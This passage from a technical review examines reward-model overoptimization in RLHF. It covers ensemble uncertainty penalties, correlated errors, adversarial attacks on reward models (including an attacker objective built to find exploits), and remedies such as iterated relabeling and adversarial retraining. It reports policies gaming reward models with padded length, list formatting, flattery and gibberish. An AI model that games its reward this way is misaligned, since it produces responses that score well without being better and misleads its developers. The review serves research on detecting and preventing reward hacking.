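independent ones would. With $\rho = 0.5$, four members are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2. In an ensemble of two reward models based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5. They used another reward model as the measure of quality, so its own errors may have made the members look less independent than they are.

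Language models from different developers share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar pattern among language models acting as judges on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs. The errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about as high as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. Leading judges shared fewer errors with open-weight judges than with one another, so combining the two groups may help more than combining leading judges from different providers.

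Shared errors can be rare on ordinary questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. The paper counts four of the six as real shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all four models followed. But an optimizer searches for cases that fool all the models, and these questions were not chosen to do that.

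Disagreement can also remain useful when the members share most of their error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines ensembles of language models that simulate users in different countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, yet about 87% of the time they disagreed more on an invalid estimated difference between countries than on a valid one. Disagreement was a less reliable guide for the estimates themselves, probably because 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's estimate from another's canceled it.

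Reward model errors cancel in a similar way when they are equal for all responses to a prompt, but errors from length bias and flattery vary between responses. *Wrong Together* also didn't optimize anything against its simulators, so its results don't show whether disagreement would remain a good guide under optimization that searches for errors the models share.

### Do adversarial examples fool several models at once?

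Work on image classifiers suggests that many isolated errors are not accidents of training, so different models may share them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict an image's class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so an alteration that exploits them in one network often fools another, an effect known as transfer.

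To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained classifier assigned it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, every image now looked mislabeled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the alterations, because learning from the visible content would have led it to the wrong class. The researchers then trained five types of network on such data. The types that learned the most from the alterations also misclassified transferred adversarial examples most often.

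Some adversarial examples fool one network but don't transfer to others. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to an image that fool one network while ten others still classify it correctly. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack of the same size fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Disagreement within an ensemble would reveal nearly all of Nakkiran's examples but miss many of those from the standard attack. Nakkiran's search avoided shared errors, whereas optimizing against an ensemble with a disagreement penalty favors them.

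How much two models share may also depend on how they are trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Ensemble members might therefore share fewer isolated errors if they are trained in different ways than if they differ only in their random seeds. However, the result doesn't show that attacks would transfer less often, because it concerns how useful the features are.

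It is unclear how far these findings about tiny pixel changes apply to reward models, which score text. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks transferred poorly between reward models, but their method would have discarded the shared errors that matter most for an ensemble.

### Which uncertainty measures respond to adversarial images?

Some measures of uncertainty fail on adversarial images even when others partly work. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compared two measures that start from several predictions for the same image. Smith and Gal produced these predictions with dropout, which randomly switches off units to create a slightly different version of the network each time, instead of training an ensemble.

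Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. It is zero if the average is certain of one class and highest if all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the $T$ individual predictions $p_i$:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

Suppose every version of the network gives an image a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The predictive entropy is 0.69 because the image is ambiguous, but the mutual information is zero because every version makes the same prediction. If half the versions instead give a 100% chance of a cat and the other half a 100% chance of a dog, both measures are 0.69. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement. Smith and Gal show that it is approximately proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities, which makes it the closest equivalent to disagreement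 between reward models.

They tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 dropout versions of a network and three attacks at two strengths. They measured how often adversarial images received higher uncertainty than unaltered or randomly perturbed ones (AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5). The table shows the results for the weaker attack strength.

| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
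|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Single gradient step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Predictive entropy did worse than guessing on every attack. The network was usually more certain about the adversarial images than about the others, because an attack that raises the probability of a wrong class also makes the prediction more confident. Mutual information tended to be higher for adversarial images, but even its best result of 0.73 would leave many attacks undetected or cause many false alarms.

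Mutual information can also never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough also removes the disagreement, even if it wasn't designed to. High scores don't limit disagreement between reward models in this way, since several models can all give very high scores and still differ by many points. In both cases, an optimizer can find inputs on which all the models are wrong in the same way.

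Smith and Gal also found such inputs far from the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had mostly sensible uncertainty near the data, but farther away it had "holes" where it confidently classified meaningless images, including one as a 2. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks closed some of these holes but not all. Ensemble members may therefore disagree little even about an input that is obviously strange to a person.

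### Is strangeness easier to recognize than error?

The best argument for uncertainty penalties is that recognizing a strange input should be easier than scoring it correctly. Scoring a strange response requires predicting what people would think of it, while recognizing it as strange requires only a model of ordinary responses. That model can be trained without preference labels, so biased labels can't distort it. A person can often tell at once that a text is unlike a reward model's training data without having any idea what score the model would give it.

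An optimizer will still search for strange responses that a detector misses, so exploitation remains a problem. The detector also penalizes responses that are new and good, although, as with dynamics models, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed exploit.

The argument holds best when reward models misjudge unfamiliar text, because the lack of data that causes these errors also makes the text recognizable as unfamiliar. Disagreement between the models also has a reasonable chance of revealing these errors, except in holes like those Smith and Gal found.

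Disagreement between reward models mostly fails to reveal learned biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because such answers are common in the training data. It could help only once optimization had made answers longer or more flattering than almost any in the data. By then the policy would already have exploited the bias across the range the data covers.

Whether disagreement between reward models reveals an isolated high-scoring input depends on the input. Gibberish looks strange whether or not the models agree on its score, which is a stronger reason to test directly for unusual text than to measure disagreement. Such a test would miss the light rewordings that reverse a reward model's preference, and disagreement would reveal those only if the rewording affected some models more than others.

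## How well have uncertainty penalties worked on reward models?

In experiments with language models, optimizing against an ensemble of reward models has usually been safer than optimizing against a single one. Subtracting the members' disagreement from their average reward sometimes works better than averaging alone and sometimes slightly worse. Policies still exploited errors shared by all the members in the experiment that checked for this most directly, but few experiments checked for it.

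### Early results with a gold reward model

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tried to use the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons people should label next, but found that this uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's error. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained language model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the penalty itself, using the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters scored two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and its scores determined the labels used to train proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Human labelers often disagree, so they also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The five members of each ensemble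 had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty. Their penalty used the variance instead of the standard deviation:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y)\big)$$

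Doubling the spread quadruples this penalty, so it is lenient on small disagreements and harsh on large ones.

With best-of-*n* sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$ and proxies of 44 million parameters, neither the ensemble's lowest score nor its penalized mean led to any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

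In the harder test, PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization without a KL penalty but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the gain in quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the ensemble's five members during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean reward, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding responses that only some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this. Disagreement can't reveal errors that all five members share. The experiment's label noise was also unlikely to cause such errors, because labels were flipped at random and not in favor of a particular kind of response, as they would be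 by a labeler who prefers long answers.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. In a third task, the reward model scored whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

They varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five used a different random seed, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models built on different pretrained models. A "finetune ensemble", the kind that Coste and colleagues used, combines five built on the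 same pretrained model.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones chose the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Shared pretraining also hid some of the error. Picking the best of 64 summaries with one of the largest reward models raised that model's own average score by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. A finetune ensemble therefore misses part of the overestimate that a pretrain ensemble can detect. Even the 1.68-point gain may include errors that all the models share.

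The table shows how often a larger reward model, T5-XXL, preferred the chosen response to one from the starting model. All the ensembles here consist of the largest reward models.

| Scoring method | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
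| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, but subtracting the standard deviation lowered the win rate in all four comparisons. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, though, it raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging over different models rather than from the uncertainty penalty.

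The results with PPO were similarly mixed. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, T5-XXL gave an average score of −0.35 to the policy trained on a single reward model, 1.22 to the one trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble, and 0.64 to the one trained on the mean minus the standard deviation. On Reddit summaries, with the largest models and the weakest KL penalty, the mean and the mean minus the standard deviation led to nearly equal scores of 2.37 and 2.40.

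### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting model and the preference data. On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its article.

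The policies that showed these exploits were trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble, so the results show that averaging failed. A penalty might also have failed, depending on how the members' scores differed. When policies were trained against individual members, three of the five members produced about as many lists as the ensemble did. If those three overrate lists equally and the other two score them correctly, a penalty of one standard deviation would not remove the exploit. Policies trained against each of the five members showed the same growth in length, which leaves even less disagreement to penalize.

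The list exploit is also harder to predict from the labels than length bias is. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the policy amplified an existing trend. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have predicted the exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate the same way. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but underestimate it far from the training data. The members of their pretrain ensembles had seen different samples of text, all from the same collection. Different seeds and samples were evidently not enough to make the members disagree about these exploits.

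### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization with best-of-*n*, and prevent it with PPO if the policy has a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Both found that ensembles work better than single reward models, so they disagree about the errors that remain.

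The main reason is that the two studies defined those errors differently. In the first, the same gold model labeled the training data and scored the final policies. If it gave higher scores to answers with lists, adding lists would count as an improvement. In the second, people supplied the preferences, and the researchers checked the policies' outputs for specific changes. A policy that fills its answers with lists could therefore pass the first study's test and fail the second's.

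The reward models also differed. Coste and colleagues got their main results with small proxy reward models, often trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Such models probably make many errors that differ from one model to the next, which an ensemble can reduce. This fits with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that caution helped slightly in only one case, with their smallest models.

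The two studies also differ in how long the policies trained at each level of KL. Coste and colleagues recorded KL and reward as training progressed, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. A policy that passes through a given KL early in training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses possible at that KL, so it may have exploited the reward model less.

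Ensemble diversity can't explain the first study's more optimistic conclusion. Its ensemble members all shared their pretraining, and ensembles of that kind were less effective in the second study.

### Can a gold reward model hide shared biases?

A gold model can hide any bias that the proxies learn from its labels. Write its score as $q + b$, where $q$ is the quality people would see in the response and $b$ is the gold model's bias. If proxy $j$ learns this score with a further shared error $c$ and an error $u_j$ of its own, it gives the response

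$$r_j = q + b + c + u_j$$

All the proxies share an error of $b + c$, but comparing them with the gold model reveals only $c$. If the gold model overrates length and every proxy learns the same rule, padding an answer raises all their scores together. The padded answer then gets no penalty, and the padding counts as an improvement in the experiment.

The choice of judge has changed results in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and with PaLM 2, a language model that was not. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking under PPO, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from the starting model. T5-XXL shared only training data with the smaller reward models, but a gold model that provides their labels can also pass on its own biases.

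Bukharin and colleagues also compared judges when they attacked three public reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's response to a second response but the judge preferred the second. Four people judged 50 samples per method, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

| Reward model attacked | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
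|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, based on Gemma | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B broadly agreed with people about two of the reward models, but not about the one built on Llama. The attacks on that model often put gibberish in the middle of a long response. The disagreement may arise because related models miss the same flaws, though one result from a small sample can't establish this. Bukharin and colleagues note that language-model judges may be fooled by the same examples as the reward models and so underestimate the attack's success.

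Llama-Nemotron 70B was also the gold model in their synthetic experiments. The proxies were based on a smaller Llama model, so they could have shared the gold model's known flaw. Such experiments can show whether a penalty removes errors that only the proxies make, but not whether it removes a bias they share with the gold model.

### Measuring uncertainty in the last layer

Ensembles are expensive, because every member has to score every response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of learned features, $e(x,y)$. Their method first summarizes the features of all responses in the preference data and then measures how well those data cover the features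 of a new response:

$$M = \kappa I + \sum_{\text{data}} e\,e^\top \qquad U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall scale of the uncertainty. Suppose there are two features that never occur together in the data, their squared values add up to 1,000 for the first and 1 for the second, and $\kappa = 1$. A response with a value of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second has an uncertainty of about $0.03b$, while a response with those values reversed has an uncertainty of about $0.71b$.

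$U$ therefore measures distance from the data rather than disagreement between ensemble members, which could help when the members all extrapolate in the same way. If very long answers have unusually large feature values, $U$ will rise even if every copy of the model would give them high scores. But answers of lengths that are common in the data will have low uncertainty, even if labelers overrate them. The theory behind the formula assumes that preferences come from a true reward with random noise, so a consistent preference for length counts as part of the true reward.

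The full method, AdvPO, doesn't penalize each response separately. It considers all last-layer weights that are plausible given the data and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them, compared with a set of reference responses. If $g$ is the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses, the worst weights lower the policy's advantage by

$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

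A per-response penalty uses the worst-case reward weights for each response separately. AdvPO uses the same weights for all responses, so unusual features that point in opposite directions cancel out, which makes it less pessimistic. A shift that affects every answer, such as added length, doesn't cancel. AdvPO can therefore penalize a broad bias in principle, but only weakly if the preference data cover that feature well.

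In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, $U$ rose as the proxy and gold scores diverged. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the divergence less well. The gold score fell during ordinary PPO training but not with AdvPO.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues also trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and people judge the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

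| Comparison | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each response vs. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs. ensemble penalty | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

On Reddit summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrank from 57 to 16 percentage points when PPO also had the reference responses, so the uncertainty estimate probably explains only part of the larger lead. The comparison with ensembles is also uneven because it matched total size, which put three small models against one larger model that could learn the preferences better.

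These results don't depend on a gold model, but they measure overall preference, not any particular shared bias. If the judges also favored longer answers, added length would have helped a policy win.

### Does disagreement indicate poor quality?

An uncertainty penalty makes sense only if responses with more disagreement tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and gold quality, using two proxies trained on the same data in a different order. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting model, so a penalty would mostly add noise there. It was −0.70 for responses from an attacker trained to make the proxies disagree. They conclude that uncertainty is informative when high but can't separate good responses from bad ones when low. This may explain why subtracting the standard deviation slightly lowered the win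 rates that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

The stronger correlation depends on how the attacker was trained. Let $R_1$ be the score from the target model, $R_2$ the score from the other model, and $T(x)$ the target's average score for the starting model's responses to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

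where $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The attacker therefore gains most by finding responses to which the second model gives very low scores, while the target still rates them above average. The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, so it is not entirely clear which of them the correlations describe. If it is the second, the −0.70 partly reflects how well the second model recognizes bad responses.

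Giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success on training prompts from 93% to 16%, under the strict criterion that the gold model must rank the response in its bottom 5%. Bukharin and colleagues had anticipated this, since two models can both give a response a high score and disagree only about how high. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor way to tell which high-scoring responses are exploits, and penalizing it can discourage good responses too.

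Ordinary overoptimization rarely produced such exploits. Bukharin and colleagues trained a normal policy against a proxy for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. The policy produced successful attacks on 7.59% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the trained attacker. Under the strict criterion, the policy's rate was 1.34% and the attacker's was still 100%. The overoptimized responses were often good but had minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

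These figures suggest that ordinary training reaches broad biases before isolated errors. But they would also be low if the gold model shared the proxy's bias toward formatting. When people judged overoptimized responses for the three public reward models, the success rates were 18% to 24%. Those experiments used different reward models, so the gap could have other causes.

The method selects for disagreement among reward models, so its attacks can't show that disagreement catches exploits in general. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

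### Training reward models on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses these attacks to correct the reward model rather than to penalize the policy. Each attack becomes the rejected response in a new training pair. The preferred response comes from the starting model and has an above-average score. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the attacks almost always succeed. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack that model. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

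Policies trained against these reward models took longer to decline in performance. With human preference data, they kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean or with that mean minus a tuned multiple of the standard deviation. In the gold-model set-up, Adv-RM raised the best score only a little, so its main benefit was preventing the later decline.

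The correction barely affected ordinary accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench, but it tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

Bukharin and colleagues also report little exploitation of length in the gold-model set-up. This is the only Adv-RM result that bears on a common bias shared by reward models, and what it can show is limited by how the gold model itself scores length. The method gives no strong reason to expect such a benefit, because the attacker isn't rewarded for finding a bias that both reward models have.

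### Better uncertainty estimates

Two papers from 2026 try to improve or compare uncertainty estimates without testing whether those estimates prevent exploitation. *RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small output networks on top of one fixed language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the language model, dropout, and a last-layer method similar to the one in AdvPO. The experiments used three preference datasets, models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and RewardBench as the test.

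Each method gives a response an interval of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, $t$ the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and $f$ the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. The paper ranks methods by

$$\frac{t}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{f}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

If $w = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, raising $f$ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the result from about 0.46 to 0.32. These confident mistakes would include any caused by a shared bias, but the measure doesn't separate them from mistakes with other causes.

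No method in *RewardUQ* was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, so *RewardUQ* recommends such starting models. This could make shared errors worse, because small networks on top of one fixed model all receive the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust when their members had different pretraining. *RewardUQ* deliberately omits reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether the better starting model or the shared errors would matter more during optimization.

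In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that predicts a range of possible ratings for each response. They calibrate these ranges with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to widen or narrow them until they contain the actual rating at least 90% of the time, a share chosen in advance.

They propose to use the width of the range in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In their example, a verbose response wrongly receives a score of 20 when the group average is 9. GRPO then strongly reinforces it and slightly discourages a good response that scored 8. Their remedy multiplies the training signal for response $i$ by

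$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ estimates the real variation in quality within the group and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$ comes from the width of the response's range. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the factor is 0.2. The overrated response still gets reinforced, only less. An uncertainty penalty could instead push its score below the average, so that training discourages it.

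Pan and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the mean squared error was 0.383 with their method and 0.473 with an ensemble, compared with 1.481 for a randomly chosen half. In the abstract, they claim that their method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments measure only prediction error, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

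The 90% guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones, and policy training can make them differ. The guarantee applies to ratings rather than true quality. If raters consistently overrate long answers, a narrow range around the inflated rating still satisfies the guarantee, so the method can't detect this bias.

### Does starting with a cautious policy help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a different kind of caution can make reward hacking worse. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, each under a different amount of pressure to stay close to the starting model. They then optimized each version against the mean score of three small reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on grade-school math problems. Their measure of cumulative damage from reward hacking was 31.1 for the version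 trained under the weakest pressure, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the one under the strongest.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall into perfectly increasing order by chance one time in six. The damage measure adds up the periods when the reward models' score exceeds accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The difference was negative for most of training, and it reached about −3 million for the least conservative policy. Such a large number suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

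Of the three policies, the most conservative produced the responses closest to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed most about those responses. If this holds up in larger experiments, ensemble disagreement can't be used as a simple measure of distance from the data. Sahoo and colleagues didn't subtract the disagreement from the reward, so their results don't show whether an uncertainty penalty would have reduced the damage. Checking exact answers to math problems at least measures quality without a reward model's bias toward length or flattery, though the study doesn't isolate either bias.

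## What can catch the exploits that an uncertainty penalty misses?

An uncertainty penalty uses only the reward models' scores, so it can't catch an error that all the models share. To catch one, developers need other information. They can collect new labels, use what they already know about features that shouldn't affect the score, or study examples of the reward model's mistakes. Each approach removes some exploits, but most don't remove a bias that human judges share with the reward model.

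Dynamics models are easier to check, mainly because engineers can compare a prediction with a measurement.

| Possible check | Dynamics model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Execute the plan and record what happens | Ask people, who may share the model's bias |
| Human judgment of an output | Is this movement physically possible? | Is this response good? |
| Known constraints | Objects don't pass through walls | Padding shouldn't raise the score |
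| Internal consistency | Does the predicted movement fit the planned actions? | Nothing to compare within a single score |

### New labels for the policy's latest responses

Engineers can get new ground truth for a robot by executing a plan and measuring the result, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. They then retrain the dynamics model on that result, as PETS does after every trial. Retraining doesn't always remove the exploit. When Agrawal and colleagues added such data, planning improved on only one of three tasks.

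The closest equivalent for a reward model is iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers collect preferences between the newest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those preferences and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 instructions in place of human labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

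In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, which gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels had no more data than the first one, but they also prevented the collapse, so labels for the policy's current responses help even without extra data.

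The gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four, whichever variant Wolf and colleagues used. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because a few badly overrated responses hardly change an average. The mismatch between the distributions grew at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

Restarting each round from the original model worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights sometimes failed to recover from earlier overoptimization even after relabeling, apparently because their responses had lost too much variety for training to find better ones. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy had learned.

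Relabeling is best suited to correcting a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, because each round adds the policy's new kinds of response to the training data. It can also correct an isolated error once the policy has found it. Each round requires new labels and another training run. However, relabeling wouldn't remove a bias in the labels. If labelers prefer flattery, each round adds more comparisons that favor flattery. This experiment couldn't detect such a bias, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

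### Using preferences to repair a dynamics model

Engineers can't always test a plan by executing it. Near-crashes, for example, are too dangerous to stage just to collect driving data. In RENEW, a method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a person instead compares two short sequences of states and actions and picks the more realistic one.

People comparing a world model's predictions must be asked about realism rather than task success. Suppose the model predicts that an agent can pass through a maze wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Someone asked which sequence is physically possible would reject the shortcut, but someone asked which is better at the task might choose it and so reinforce the exploit.

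Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward score with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to a sequence $\sigma$:

$$\ell_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Training then makes the transitions in the preferred sequence more probable relative to those in the other sequence. Most of RENEW's queries are about transitions from states where an ensemble of models disagrees. RENEW fine-tunes the model on the answers, recomputes the disagreement and repeats the process.

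With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen states. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, where RENEW reached 94.9% and random selection reached 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random states made the model's predictions worse, while RENEW improved them.

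It takes many comparisons to replace a measurement. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they used a million comparisons to match or beat models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A program with access to the true dynamics made all these comparisons, so the results don't show how well people would do. The experiments also measured only prediction accuracy and didn't have a planner search for exploits in the repaired model.

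RENEW could still miss errors on which the ensemble agrees, because it would generate few questions about them. The mislabeled positions behind the Wall failures are a likely example. Even if a person were asked about them, they might not notice that an agent moves half as far as it should, whereas a cube following an empty gripper is obviously wrong.

A reward model's developers could likewise ask a narrower question than which response people prefer, such as whether a factual claim is true. This would help catch flattery that endorses a false belief, but much of what makes a story or advice good is a matter of preference.

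### Telling the reward model what to ignore

Developers often know that a feature shouldn't affect the score, even if the labels reward it. Two methods from 2024 use this knowledge. RRM, short for robust reward model training, alters the training data so that length, style or off-topic content can't predict which response wins. ODIN separates the part of the reward that reflects length from the part that reflects quality, so that training can use only the quality part.

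Developers can weaken a reward model's bias without new human judgments by altering its training data. For example, they can pair a prompt with two answers to a different prompt and label the pair a tie, because both answers are about equally useless. Suppose one answer is 200 tokens longer and the reward model adds 0.005 points per token. The longer answer then scores 1 point higher, which gives it a predicted 73% chance of winning. The loss on a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, so training reduces the weight on length.

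This approach targets learned biases, including those that every member of an ensemble shares, but it requires retraining the reward model. The main difficulty, as with earlier attempts to remove length bias and flattery, is that a feature that is irrelevant in one answer may be relevant in another.

A developer also has to know about the feature in advance, and nothing in the labels pointed to the list exploit that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

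### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples of failure instead of a list of irrelevant features. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version with one kind of fault. Some faulty answers cite invented authorities, while others skip a reasoning step, agree too readily with the user or drop necessary caveats. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the faulty answers were on average only 1% longer, so length bias explains few of the reward models' mistakes on these pairs.

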